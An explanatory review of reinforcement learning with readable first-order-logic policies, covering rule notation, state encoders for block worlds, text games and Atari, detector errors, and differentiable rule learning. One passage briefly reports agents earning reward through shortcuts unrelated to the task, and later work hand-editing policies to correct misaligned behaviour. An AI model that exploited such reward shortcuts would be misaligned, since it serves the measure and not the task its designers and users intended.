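# Reinforcement learning with readable first-order-logic policies, and its limits in complex environments

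## What a logic policy is and why researchers want one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error, without being shown the right actions. The agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then changes to a new state and returns a number, the reward. Over many rounds, the agent adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Its policy maps each state it observes to probabilities over actions, and in most recent work a neural network computes that mapping.

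A smaller group of researchers replaces the network with rules about objects, in the notation of first-order logic. *Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has an example from DoorKey, a grid world where the agent needs a key to get through a door:

```
pickup(X) ← key(X), door(Y), samecolor(X,Y)
```

In English, the rule is to pick up X if X is a key and there is a door of the same colour. In that paper, people supply the rule as advice to a neural learner, but in most of the work that follows, the agent has to learn its rules. A logic policy is a set of such action rules, each with a weight. Researchers hope that a person can read the rules and check the agent's behaviour before anyone relies on it.

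### The learning problem

Researchers usually model the task as a Markov decision process, which specifies the states the environment can be in, the actions the agent can take, and two functions. The transition function gives the probability of each next state based only on the current state and action, and the reward function determines the reward for each step. The agent knows neither function in advance. It tries to maximise the return, which is the sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … of the rewards it collects. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

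*Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Luo, 2019) uses a task small enough to follow by hand. The agent must take apart a column of four blocks by moving one block at a time. Each move has a penalty of 0.02, and finishing gives a reward of 1. The task takes at least three moves, so the best possible return is 0.94 when later rewards are counted in full.

Policy-gradient methods run the agent under its current policy, then adjust the policy's parameters slightly to make actions with high returns more probable. This requires the policy's probabilities to change smoothly with its parameters. Neural networks easily meet this requirement, but ordinary logic does not, because its statements are either true or false. Much of the engineering in this field goes into working around this limitation.

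A neural policy is hard to interpret even in the block task. Jiang and Luo's comparison network is far smaller than networks that play video games from pixels, with only two hidden layers, of 20 and 10 units. But its input is a 7 × 7 × 7 grid of zeros and ones that records which block sits where, so the first layer alone has 6,860 weights. No single weight stands for "this block is free to move". What the network has learned about blocks is spread across all the weights, so someone who wants to know what it would do with a different arrangement has little choice but to run it.

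### Readable by construction, or explained afterwards

One response is to keep the network and use a second program to explain it, either by fitting a simpler model to the network's choices or by highlighting the parts of the image that influenced a decision. The other is to restrict the policy from the start to a form that people can read, such as a small decision tree, a short program or a list of rules. In *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Glanois, Weng and colleagues (2021) reserve "explainability" for the first approach, which requires an extra operation after training, and "interpretability" for the second, where it is a property of the model. They acknowledge that many writers use the two words interchangeably, so the labels "explained afterwards" and "readable by construction" are safer.

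*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known case against explaining a black-box model after it is trained. If an explanation matched the original model perfectly, Rudin argues, nobody would need the original. So every explanation of this kind is wrong somewhere, and the user cannot tell where. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time misleads the user the other 10%. Even one that always agreed could misdescribe the model's reasoning, because two models can give the same answers for different reasons. Rudin's example is a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in her data, so a second model could reproduce the predictions fairly well from race, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the first model uses race. Heat maps over images show where the relevant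 pixels are but not what the network does with them. Rudin shows nearly identical maps for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same picture.

Her cases come from prediction (bail, parole, image labels), where no agent acts over time. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) extend her criticism to agents in *Towards a Research Community in Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*. An agent may earn its reward through a shortcut, a feature that leads to reward in training but isn't what the task is about, and they cite work in which heat maps were particularly misleading about agents' decisions. They build readable policies themselves, so they are hardly neutral, but the point about heat maps does not depend on that.

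The line between the two approaches is not always clear. Suppose a decision tree is fitted to imitate a trained network. The policy is readable by construction if the tree then controls the agent, but if the network stays in control, the tree is only an explanation after the fact, with all the problems Rudin raises. A readable policy can also be explained further. Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction*, present a logic policy called NUDGE and compute how much each input fact mattered to each decision. *TREX* (2026), a paper on explaining agents with several objectives, separates global explanations of an agent's overall behaviour from local explanations of single decisions. A logic policy offers something of each, since the whole rule set describes the behaviour and the rule that applied in a given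 state accounts for the action there.

A policy written in a readable form can still be hard to read. Glanois and colleagues call a model "simulatable" if a person could work through it by hand. A very deep decision tree fails that test, and a policy with a thousand rules presumably would too, while a neural network with a handful of hidden units may pass. "Readable by construction" therefore describes an aim and a choice of form, and experiments are needed to show whether people can actually read the result.

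### First-order logic with four blocks

Take four blocks, a, b, c and d, and a floor. Block a stands on the floor with b on top of it and c on top of b; d stands alone. The goal is to get a onto b. In first-order logic the situation looks like this:

```
on(a,floor)   on(b,a)   on(c,b)   on(d,floor)
top(c)   top(d)   isFloor(floor)   goal_on(a,b)
```

The names a, b, c, d and floor stand for objects. A predicate is a named property or relation. For example, top(X) means that X is the highest block in its column, and on(X,Y) means that X rests directly on Y. The capital letters are variables, which can stand for any object. Replacing the variables with particular objects gives a ground atom, or fact, such as on(b,a).

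A rule has a head, to the left of the arrow, and a body, to the right. The head holds whenever every atom in the body holds. Hazra and De Raedt (2023), in *Deep Explainable Relational Reinforcement Learning*, report that their agent learned two rules for this kind of task:

```
move(X,Y) ← top(X), on(X,Z), isFloor(Y)
move(X,Y) ← top(X), top(Y), goal_on(X,Y)
```

When the head is an action, "holds" means the policy favours the action. In the state above, the first rule applies with X = c, Z = b and Y = floor, so the agent puts c on the floor. Now b is on top of its column, so the agent moves it to the floor by the same rule. Both a and b are then free, so the second rule applies for the first time and the agent moves a onto b.

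The first rule never moves block d to the floor, where it already is, because Hazra and De Raedt adopt a convention that different variables must stand for different objects. For d, both Z and Y would have to be the floor, which the convention forbids. The printed rule is readable but does not state this convention, so a reader who did not know it would predict some pointless moves that the agent never makes.

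Rule notation leaves implicit the quantifiers "for all" and "there is", which logicians would write out. A variable in the head means "for all", and a variable that occurs only in the body means "there is". The first rule therefore holds for all X and Y, and requires that there is some Z on which X rests.

Propositional logic is simpler and has no variables, so it treats "c is on b" and "b is on a" as two unrelated statements. There, the first rule would need a separate version for each pair of a block to move and a block beneath it, which makes 12 rules for four blocks and 90 for ten. A policy that had learned the 12 rules would not cover a fifth block, while the rule with variables covers any number of blocks. Hazra and De Raedt point out that their two rules also work for a new goal, such as c on d, with only the goal fact changed.

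Most systems use only a fragment of first-order logic. *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), for instance, defines a symbolic policy with Horn clauses, which in the usual form have a single atom as head and a list of atoms as body. These fragments usually exclude function symbols, which build new terms from old ones. A successor function, for example, can generate infinitely many terms (0, the successor of 0, the successor of that, and so on). Without functions, a finite set of objects yields a finite set of ground atoms, so a program can store the state as a list with one number per atom. With five objects, the predicate "on" yields 25 atoms, including impossible ones like on(a,a).

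Negation is often missing too. Full first-order logic can define top(X) directly: X is on top if there is no Y such that on(Y,X). Jiang and Luo use Datalog, a rule language that in their version has no "not", so their agent cannot express this definition, and the environment has to report top as a separate fact. Delfosse and colleagues give a rule with a negated atom for a game called Getout, in which the agent goes right if it does not have the key and the key is to the right. But their formal definition of a rule allows only plain atoms in the body. One way to reconcile the two is to treat "does not have the key" as an atom in its own right, and Hazra and De Raedt mention that their system could handle negated atoms this way.

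### From state to action

Jiang and Luo divide a logic policy into parts, and the division fits most later systems as well:

```
policy(s) = p_A( f( p_S(s) ) )
```

Here s is the raw state, such as the positions of the blocks or the pixels of a game screen. The state encoder p_S turns it into ground atoms. The reasoner f applies the weighted rules to those atoms and gives each possible conclusion, including action atoms like move(c,floor), a degree of truth between 0 and 1. The action decoder p_A converts the action atoms' degrees into probabilities. NUDGE has the same three parts under other names, except that its encoder already outputs degrees. In one illustration, it gives 0.8 to the fact that a certain object is the agent and 0.3 to the fact that two objects are close to each other.

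Jiang and Luo found that the decoder's design determines whether the learned rules make sense. Suppose the rules give move(c,floor) a degree of 0.9 and each of the other 24 moves 0. The obvious decoder divides every degree by their sum, so move(c,floor) gets probability 1, as it would with a degree of only 0.1. Training therefore doesn't push the degree towards 1, and they report that in practice the result was "tricky policies". Their own decoder divides by the sum only when the sum is at least 1. Below that, it shares the missing amount equally among all the actions. Here the missing 0.1 adds 0.004 to each of the 25 moves, and move(c,floor) ends up at 0.904. Giving a good rule a low weight now reduces the agent's reward by making it move at random more often, so training pushes the weights of good rules towards 1.

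In NUDGE, several rules can lead to the same action for different reasons, such as going right to fetch the key or to reach the door. The decoder scores each action by taking a smooth version of the maximum over that action's rules, then uses a softmax function to turn the scores into probabilities.

The part people can read is f. The encoder and decoder may be hand-written code, as in Jiang and Luo's experiments, or neural networks, which their framework also permits. If a network determines whether two objects are close, a rule that uses closeby(X,Y) is only as clear as the network's criterion for closeness. More generally, Glanois and colleagues require an interpretable agent to have intelligible inputs as well as intelligible decisions.

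### Where the idea comes from

Researchers combined logic with sequential decision-making before deep reinforcement learning existed. In 2001, as Jiang and Luo recount, Boutilier, Reiter and Price solved decision processes in first-order form by dynamic programming, but they needed to know the transition and reward functions in advance. Dzeroski et al. (2001) dropped that requirement in *Relational Reinforcement Learning*, where an agent had to learn a policy in a blocks world without knowing what its actions would do. These early learners relied on symbolic operations that have no gradient, so they could not use the gradient-based methods that later became central to deep learning. In 2018 Evans and Grefenstette showed how to learn rules by gradient descent from labelled examples, and a year later Jiang and Luo trained such rules from reward in a system called NLRL.

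### What the rules promise, and what they cost

Besides readability, advocates claim that logic policies should carry over to larger problems, because their rules mention no particular object. Jiang and Luo trained rules on four blocks, and the rules stayed near the optimum with seven blocks, while the comparison network did no better than random moves. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the network, which had trained from a single starting arrangement and received only positions. The logic agent received facts like on and top, which describe any arrangement in the same terms. Some of the transfer may therefore come from the facts and not from the rules.

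If people can read a policy, they should also be able to repair it. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) edited policies for Atari games by hand to correct misaligned behaviour. Their policies were compact decision-tree programs distilled from other trained policies, so the result supports the general claim about readable policies but leaves open how well it holds for weighted logical rules.

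Someone has to choose a logic policy's predicates, such as `on`, `top` and `goal_on`, and write or train the encoder that computes them. Glanois and colleagues count this requirement among the major drawbacks of the relational approach, which they judge poorly suited to complex tasks and noisy real environments. Other readable policies have the same difficulty. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018), whose policies are short programs, confined its experiments to environments with symbolic inputs and left perception to future work.

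Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, but she argues this chiefly for structured data with naturally meaningful features, which limits how far her argument supports logic policies. A block world provides such features almost directly, whereas the raw state of an Atari game is a grid of coloured pixels. If an agent's predicates leave out the colour of a ghost, it cannot learn any rule that depends on that colour.

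## Turning the environment into logical facts

The state encoder does little in block and grid worlds. In text games it has to extract facts from sentences, and in Atari games it has to find the objects first. In most of these systems, people choose the predicates for each task.

### Block worlds and grid worlds

In a block world the encoder is a few lines of code that look up each block's position. The cost lies in the number of atoms. A predicate's arity is its number of arguments. With n objects, a predicate of arity k yields nᵏ ground atoms, one for each way to fill its k places. Four blocks and a floor make five objects, seven blocks and a floor make eight, and ten blocks and a floor make eleven:

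| Predicate | Arity | 5 objects | 8 objects | 11 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on(X,Y) | 2 | 25 | 64 | 121 |
| top(X) | 1 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| isFloor(X) | 1 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| All state atoms | | 35 | 80 | 143 |
| move(X,Y), the action | 2 | 25 | 64 | 121 |

With four blocks, the encoder outputs a list of 35 numbers. Goal facts such as goal_on(a,b) would add another 25. Most of the 35 numbers are zero. In the earlier example, with c on b on a and d alone, only seven atoms are true. Nine of the 25 on-atoms can never be true, because no object rests on itself and the floor rests on nothing. The encoding loses only the positions of the columns along the floor, so two arrangements with the same columns in a different order yield the same facts. This aliasing is harmless because the task doesn't depend on where a column stands.

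Predicates with more arguments produce more atoms. A predicate between(X,Y,Z) would have 125 atoms with five objects and 1,331 with eleven. The number of ground versions of a rule grows in the same way, with the number of variables as the exponent. The rule that moves a top block to the floor has three variables, so five objects give it 125 ground versions, or 60 if different variables must stand for different objects.

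The number of ground atoms and ground rules matters because the reasoner has to hold them all in memory. *BlendRL* (2024), which describes an agent that combines rules with a neural network, compares two reasoners on the Atari game Seaquest. The reasoner in NUDGE needs memory in proportion to the number of ground rules times the number of ground atoms, and a 40 GB graphics card could hold at most 100 parallel copies of the game. A graph-based reasoner, whose memory grows with the sum of the two numbers, allowed more than 500. Assigning types to a predicate's arguments also reduces the number of atoms. If on_ladder accepts only a player in its first place and a ladder in its second, one player and three ladders yield three atoms instead of 16.

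Grid worlds work much like block worlds, since the simulator stores what each cell contains. The designer still has to decide what counts as an object. If every cell of a 5 × 5 grid is an object, a predicate adjacent(X,Y) has 625 atoms, so treating only the keys, doors and other items as objects usually takes less computation.

### Facts from sentences

In a text game, the player reads a description of a room and types commands. *Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with First-Order Logic* (Kimura, Ono and colleagues, 2021) describes a logic agent built for one such game in TextWorld, a framework for generating text games. The agent walks through connected rooms until it finds a coin. Every command is a verb and an object, such as "go east" or "take coin".

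Their encoder first uses a semantic parser to determine what the description mentions, such as exits to the north and south. It then looks up each word's class in ConceptNet, a network of everyday word meanings, where "east" is a direction and "coin" is a kind of money. The class determines which part of the policy handles the word, so whatever the agent learns about going east also applies to the other directions. Finally, the encoder adds facts from a record of the agent's earlier moves, because the room description does not show where the agent has been. Five facts cover which objects the agent has found, four cover which directions it has visited, and four cover which direction it originally came from. With a negated copy of each fact, that makes 26 inputs.

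The policy is a Logical Neural Network, in which each unit computes a weighted version of "and", "or" or "not". Kimura and colleagues connect the facts to a layer of "and" units, and connect those units to a single "or" unit. A value counts as true if it reaches a threshold α between 0.5 and 1, and as false if it is at most 1 − α. As in ordinary deep Q-learning, the program stores the agent's observations, actions and rewards, then repeatedly draws small batches from this store to adjust the weights. It also adds new "and" units during training. In the NUDGE paper, Delfosse and colleagues point out that their own system assigns weights to whole rules rather than to logical operators.

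From the connections with high weights, Kimura and colleagues read off these rules for games of medium difficulty (in simplified notation):

```
take(x) ← find(x)                                   (x is money)
go(x)   ← find(x), not visited(x), not initial(x)   (x is a direction)
go(x)   ← find(x), all visited, initial(x)          (x is a direction)
```

The agent takes any coin it sees, tries exits it has not used, and goes back the way it came when no unused exits are left. This is depth-first search, a textbook method for exploring a maze.

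All the agents trained on 50 small games, with the coin at least five steps away, and then played 50 unseen games with distances from 5 to 25. On the hard version, four of the five agents did as follows, averaged over five random seeds:

| Agent | Input | Reward after 100 epochs | Reward after 2,000 epochs | Steps after 2,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM-DQN++, a neural text agent | text | 0.00 | 0.04 | 96.6 |
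| Neural Logic Machine | 26 facts | 0.01 | 0.66 | 64.0 |
| Ordinary neural network | 26 facts | 0.19 | 0.97 | 46.3 |
| Logical Neural Network | 26 facts | 0.95 | 1.00 | 42.0 |

The most informative comparison is with the ordinary network, which used the same 26 facts. It eventually almost matched the logical policy, and it also reached a reward of 1.00 on the easy and medium games. The policy's logical form therefore mainly made learning faster, while most of the final score seems to come from the facts. The comparison with the text agent is also uneven, because the facts include a record of visited rooms, whereas Kimura and colleagues chose a text agent without the memory units that a related version has.

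With ConceptNet, people don't have to sort words into classes by hand, but they still have to write the extraction code and choose the facts. The facts chosen here supplied much of the solution. They recorded which exits the agent had used and which way it came in, and this is the information a depth-first search has to track.

### Objects from an Atari console's memory

Atari games don't supply facts or sentences, so the usual solution is to extract a list of objects and compute the facts from it. *OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) provides such lists for a few dozen games. Each object has a category, position, width, height and colour. Some also have attributes such as the direction a skier faces or the level of an oxygen bar.

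OCAtari has two ways to find the objects. One searches the picture for known colours in known places. In Pong, for example, the opponent's paddle has the same colour as the score, but its location distinguishes it because it always stays within a certain area of the screen. The other reads the game's memory, which is only 128 bytes on an Atari 2600. To find out what the bytes mean, the researchers had people or programs play while the picture-based method tracked the objects, and looked for correlations between the objects' positions and each byte. They also changed individual bytes and watched what happened on the screen. Some games needed more decoding. In Kangaroo, several bytes together determine the player's position, with the height stored as a category.

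The memory-based method is on average 50 times faster, which matters for agents that train on millions of frames. It can also detect objects that aren't visible on screen. Ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man, for example, blink but stay in memory while they are invisible, so the agent gets information that a human player can't see at that moment.

Delfosse and colleagues define objects as small elements that the agent can interact with, and treat everything else as background. Their list of objects also leaves out the maze in Ms. Pac-Man, which is not in memory and which they had not found a good way to represent. An agent that relies on the list has facts about where the ghosts are but none about the walls. In Pong, leaving out the borders does no harm, because the agent can learn where they are.

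### From positions to degrees of truth

A list of positions is not yet a set of facts. A valuation function turns the attributes of one or more objects into a ground atom's degree of truth. To compute closeby in NUDGE, Delfosse and colleagues look up the positions of the two objects and classify the distance between them as close or not. Shindo, Dhami and Kersting (2021), in *Neuro-Symbolic Forward Reasoning*, give a simple formula for this, originally for classifying images:

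```
closeby(A,B) = σ(w·d + b),   where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)
```

Here d is the distance between the objects' centres, and the sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For example, if the player is at (40, 100) and an enemy is at (52, 109), they are 12 pixels apart horizontally and 9 vertically, so d = 15. With w = −0.25 and b = 5, w·d + b = 1.25, and closeby(player, enemy) is about 0.78. At 20 pixels it would be 0.5, and at 40 pixels less than 0.01. Because the function is smooth, gradients can also adjust w and b, and Shindo, Dhami and Kersting train such parameters on examples of the concept.

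People chose NUDGE's predicates separately for each game, with six for Getout, nine for a game about fish, and eight for a game about keys and chests. The Getout list includes not_have_key, so NUDGE treats the negated condition as a separate atom. Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that their method can approximate a neural policy only if the predicates and objects are expressive enough.

A predicate can test more than its name suggests. In *BlendRL*, where a language model wrote the valuation functions, left_of(player, ladder) in Kangaroo also requires the player to be on the same level as the ladder. This is reasonable, since a ladder two floors up is no use to the player, and "left of" needs a different meaning in each of the three games that *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) considers. But someone who reads only the rule will not know about the extra condition.

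Some of the functions printed in the appendix of *BlendRL* look wrong. In Seaquest the player collects up to six divers and takes them to the surface, and one rule sends the player up if full_divers holds. *BlendRL* gives the degree of truth of full_divers as σ(1/(6 − n)), where n is the number of divers on board. The result is 1 with six divers, but 0.73 with five and 0.54 with none. The printed function for closeness rises with distance, when it should fall. The appendix may not match the code that ran, but a reader couldn't find mistakes like these by reading the rules, because the rules are the same whether the functions are right or wrong.

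### Learning to detect the objects

OCAtari works because researchers decoded each game's memory, but real-world cameras provide no such memory. Several groups have therefore trained networks to perform part of the encoding.

In *End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Textual Explanations*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) start from general-purpose vision models. For each game, they let a trained neural agent play for about 10,000 frames. One vision model outlines the objects and another tracks them from frame to frame. These models are too slow to run during training, so Luo and colleagues train a smaller network to predict whether each object is present, where it is and how large it is. This network keeps learning while the agent plays, from both the outlined frames and the reward. Luo and colleagues report that learning from the reward improved both the predicted positions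 and the score.

Luo and colleagues' system, INSIGHT, needs no hand-written list of objects or predicates, but its policy is a set of equations that add and multiply object coordinates rather than a set of logical rules. A reader has to work out which variable belongs to which object, and the equations contain no concepts such as closeness. Luo and colleagues therefore give GPT-4 a description of the game and ask it to link the variables to objects and explain the policy in words. INSIGHT replaces the hand-made detector but does little to solve the problem of choosing meaningful predicates.

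Another source of training signals is logic itself. Amador and Gierasimczuk (2025), in *SymDQN*, use Logic Tensor Networks, a framework that computes the degree of truth of whole formulas and trains networks to increase it. Their agent moves around a 5 × 5 grid and consumes crosses, circles and squares, which are worth +1, −1 and 0 points. A program cuts the image into 25 patches, and a network gives each patch a degree of truth for each of five labels. Nobody tells the network which label is correct. Instead, it has to satisfy three formulas:

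- Every shape has a label.
- No shape has two different labels.
- Different shapes do not share a label.

Suppose the network gives one patch a truth degree of 0.9 for one label and 0.8 for another. The framework multiplies degrees for "and", so "the patch has both labels" is true to degree 0.72 and its negation to degree 0.28. Training increases the negation's degree, which rises to 0.91 if the 0.8 falls to 0.1.

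From the formulas, the network learns to tell the shapes apart but not what each one is. With five shapes and five labels there are 120 ways to pair them, and all of them satisfy the formulas. Amador and Gierasimczuk add steps to give the labels meaning. The agent locates itself by finding the one shape that always appears exactly once, and another network learns how much reward each shape brings. People still supply the division into 25 patches, the number of labels and a function for how each action changes the agent's position. The action values also come from a neural network, so only the recognition of shapes and some guidance for the learner are symbolic. Cutting the image into cells works here because the grid is regular. A game with objects of different sizes at arbitrary positions would need an object detector.

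Prabhakar, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Imitation Learning with Human Guidance*, train a network to predict logical facts directly from the screen, using OCAtari to provide the correct facts for each training frame. Their agent learns by copying a human player, not from reward. The loss function, as printed, penalises the network only for giving true facts a low value. A network that gave every fact a high value would minimise this loss, so the actual code presumably has a second term for false facts.

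The new element is data on where the player was looking, which another network learns to predict as a heat map whose values add up to 1. The system adds up the heat inside each object's bounding box and uses the totals to lower the degree of truth of facts about objects the player ignored. For a fact about two objects with heat s₁ and s₂, it multiplies the degree of truth by 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂). If the player's own figure has 0.5 of the heat and an enemy has 0.3, the factor is 0.65, and a closeby fact with a degree of 0.8 drops to 0.52. For an equally close enemy with only 0.05 of the heat, it drops to 0.42. The gap is small because both facts also involve the player's figure, which has a lot of the heat. Anyone reading closeby in a rule therefore has to remember that its value depends on attention as well as distance.

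Gaze data made a large difference in one of the three games. Over 50 test runs, the average score in Asterix was 2,519 without gaze data and 6,308 with it, although the scores varied widely (standard deviation 3,766). In Seaquest the average rose only from 454 to 502, and in Freeway from 24.6 to 30.0. A neural network that imitated the same player without gaze data scored 306 in Asterix, 139 in Seaquest and 29.7 in Freeway. Prabhakar and colleagues wrote the predicates and candidate rules by hand for each game, so the logic agents received from experts some of what the neural network had to learn from examples.

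### Learning the predicates

A learner could also define the predicates itself. Sha, Shindo and colleagues (2024), in *EXPIL*, begin with a replay buffer, a record of states and actions from a trained agent. They supply only two concepts, distance and direction, and let the program divide them into ranges. A distance of up to 100 metres, for example, becomes 100 candidate predicates:

```
Distance_[0,1)   Distance_[1,2)   ...   Distance_[99,100)
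```

The program then scores each candidate by its average degree of truth over the states where the agent took a particular action. Suppose the buffer contains 50 states where the agent jumped, and an enemy was less than one metre away in 45 of them. Then Distance_[0,1)(agent, enemy) scores 0.9 for jumping. Sha and colleagues call this score "necessity". Necessity alone would favour predicates that are always true, so they also check how often a predicate holds in states where the agent did something else. The program can join several ranges with "or" to form a broader predicate, such as one that holds for any distance below three metres.

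These invented predicates are easier to interpret than most because each one refers to a measurable range. But Distance_[0,1) has no meaning in the game until someone notices that it matters for avoiding enemies. The method also makes the counting problem worse because 100 distance predicates over three objects yield 900 ground atoms, so the program has to discard most candidates early.

Sha and colleagues' method still needs a trained agent to learn from, and it takes the objects directly from the environment. A predicate that depends on anything other than distance and direction, such as whether the player has a key, would have to come from another source.

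### What happens when the detector makes mistakes

Small Atari objects are hard for neural detectors. In *OCAtari*, Delfosse and colleagues compare detection methods on seven games using F1, which combines the share of detected objects that are real with the share of real objects that the detector finds. SPACE, a method that learns to find objects without labels, averages 31.5%, and scores 3.6% on Tennis and 0.4% on Ms. Pac-Man. SPOC, a later method, averages 77.3%. OCAtari's memory-based method averages 93.9%, but the reference for that score is OCAtari's own picture-based method, so the score partly measures how well the two agree. For instance, blinking ghosts lower the score in Ms. Pac-Man.

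Luo and colleagues report that performance suffered considerably in an earlier system that took its objects from SPACE and kept the detector fixed while the agent learned. They attribute this to the detector being unable to improve from reward. Given SPACE's scores, another likely reason is that the policy never received many of the objects.

The most direct test is in *BlendRL*, which hid each detected object with a fixed probability, between 10% and 50%, after training. Performance fell markedly in the three games, and in Seaquest, which has many enemies, the agents also survived for much less time. The test covers only missing objects, not misplaced or mislabeled ones. The agents had trained with complete object lists, and *BlendRL* suggests that training with noise would make them more robust.

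Rules are sensitive to missing objects. A rule that sends the player towards a ladder needs both the player and the ladder. If the detector misses each of them 10% of the time, independently, the rule has both in 81% of frames. If it misses each 50% of the time, the rule has both in only a quarter of frames. Missing an enemy is more dangerous. BlendRL's agent relies on its rules when nothing threatening is near and on a neural network otherwise, so when the detector misses a nearby enemy, the agent treats the situation as safe and walks towards the ladder.

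Uncertainty weakens a rule even when the detector finds the object. In NUDGE's illustration, the agent's type is certain to degree 0.8, the enemy's type to degree 0.6, and their closeness to degree 0.3. NUDGE multiplies the degrees of the atoms in a rule's body, so the condition for jumping away from the enemy holds only to degree 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.144. If both types were certain, it would hold to degree 0.3.

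The published comparisons make it hard to tell how much score an agent loses by detecting its own objects, because they change several things at once. In Asterix, the gaze-guided system averaged 6,308 from the screen, and NUDGE averaged 6,259 with objects from OCAtari and rules from experts. But the gaze-guided system copied a human, while NUDGE learned from reward. In Seaquest, *BlendRL* lists a score of 2,666 for INSIGHT, which detects its own objects, and 64 for NUDGE. The form of the policy evidently mattered far more there than the detector. A clean test would train the same rules twice, once with true objects and once with detected ones, and none of these comparisons does that.

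## How an agent learns rules from reward

Once an encoder supplies facts, the agent has to find rules that earn reward. Early learners did this indirectly, by estimating how good each action was and storing the estimates in a logical tree. Later ones write out many candidate rules before training, then use gradients to adjust the rules' weights.

### Value estimates in a logical tree

Relational reinforcement learning, which Dzeroski, De Raedt and Blockeel first published in 1998 and Dzeroski et al. presented in a longer article in 2001, builds on Q-learning. The Q-value of an action in a state is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action and then acts as well as possible. After each move, a Q-learner shifts its estimate towards this target:

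```
Q(s,a) = r + γ · max Q(s′,a′)
```

Here r is the reward, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The simplest form of Q-learning uses a table with one entry for each state-action pair, so nothing the agent learns about moving block c helps it move block d.

Dzeroski et al. replaced the table with a regression tree whose questions are logical. *Relational Reinforcement Learning via Sampling the Space* explains that such a tree divides the possible states into regions and gives each region one constant value. Here is an invented example for the goal of putting A on B, with a reward of 1 for success and γ = 0.9:

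```
Does the action put A on B?
  yes: 1.0
  no:  Are A and B both free?
         yes: 0.9
         no:  0.8
```

A and B are variables, so the same tree works for putting a on b and for putting c on d. In the blocks world, this let Dzeroski et al.'s agent generalize beyond a particular goal and apply what it had learned to more complex situations.

Learning values becomes harder in larger problems because there are more distinct values to represent. The last region of the example tree mixes cases with true values of 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 and less, depending on how many blocks are in the way, so the learner has to keep splitting it. The same thing happens when the task is to take a column apart. With four blocks, the best first move is worth 0.9² = 0.81, because two more moves must follow. With seven blocks, it is worth 0.9⁵ = 0.59, a value that never came up with four blocks. Yet the right action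 in both cases is to put the top block on the floor. A policy only has to represent the action, and some relational learners fitted trees to policies instead of values.

Finding good questions for the tree is also hard, because a question can combine several atoms and there are enormously many combinations. Jiang and Luo add that most of these learners received ready-made helper predicates, such as one that counts blocks, and that symbolic learning methods scale poorly to more complex tasks.

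### Rules with trainable weights

Inductive logic programming is the task of building rules from examples. To learn the predicate "even", for instance, a program might receive the facts zero(0), succ(0,1), succ(1,2) and so on, where succ(X,Y) means Y comes directly after X. It also receives positive examples such as even(0) and even(2), and negative examples such as even(1). Traditional programs look for rules that derive every positive example and no negative one, so a single wrong label can rule out the intended solution.

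*Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (Evans and Grefenstette, 2017) introduced differentiable inductive logic programming (∂ILP), which turns this search into an optimisation problem that gradient descent can solve. A valuation vector holds one number between 0 and 1 for each ground atom, representing confidence that the atom is true. Known facts start at 1 and all other atoms at 0, although an image classifier can also supply values in between.

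The program then writes out candidate rules. A rule template specifies how many extra variables a rule may have and whether its body may contain predicates that the program is still learning. The program generates every rule that fits the template, with exactly two atoms in the body, no named objects and no predicate with more than two arguments. The limit of two atoms costs nothing in principle, because an invented predicate can split a longer rule. For example, "p if q, r and s" becomes "p if q and t" together with "t if r and s". In the task of learning even numbers, one solution was:

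```
even(X)   ← zero(X)
even(X)   ← even(Y), pred(Y,X)
pred(X,Y) ← succ(X,Z), succ(Z,Y)
```

The program invented pred, which turns out to mean "Y is two more than X".

∂ILP defines each learned predicate by two rules and gives every possible pair of candidates a trainable weight W. A softmax function turns the weights into shares that add up to 1:

```
share of pair (j,k) = exp(W[j,k]) / sum of exp(W) over all pairs
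```

With only three pairs and weights of 2, 0 and 0, the shares would be about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. Training changes the weights until, ideally, one pair's share is close to 1.

To see how the program applies a candidate, take this rule about blocks:

```
above(X,Y) ← on(X,Z), on(Z,Y)
```

Suppose an uncertain encoder gives on(c,b) a value of 0.9, on(b,a) 0.7, on(c,d) 0.1 and on(d,a) 0.3. ∂ILP multiplies values for "and", so the evidence for above(c,a) is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 through b and 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 through d. It keeps the larger value, 0.63, and does the same when the two rules in a pair reach the same conclusion. Then it averages the results from all the pairs, weighted by their shares. If the pair containing this rule has a share of 0.79 and the other pairs give above(c,a) a value of 0, the average is about 0.50.

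The last operation merges this result with the atom's previous value by a smooth version of "or", the probabilistic sum:

```
a ⊕ b = a + b − ab
```

The previous value of above(c,a) was 0, so its value is now 0.50. The program repeats the procedure a fixed number of times so that conclusions from one step can serve as facts in the next. But the same rule also derives the same conclusion again from the same facts, which raises the value to 0.50 + 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.75 in the second step and 0.875 in the third. Evans and Grefenstette interpret the values as probabilities, but this interpretation is loose because repeating a deduction adds no new evidence.

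They chose these operations mainly for their gradients. With a product, a change in either atom changes the result, whereas the minimum, another common version of "and", depends only on the smaller value. They tested the alternatives on 20 small tasks, with 200 random initialisations for each. In one version of the even-number task, the product led to a correct solution in 100% of the runs and the minimum in 44%. When they kept the product but merged old and new values by taking the maximum instead of the probabilistic sum, 34% of the runs succeeded. But in a task about multiples of five, the product succeeded in only 14% of the runs and the minimum in 35%.

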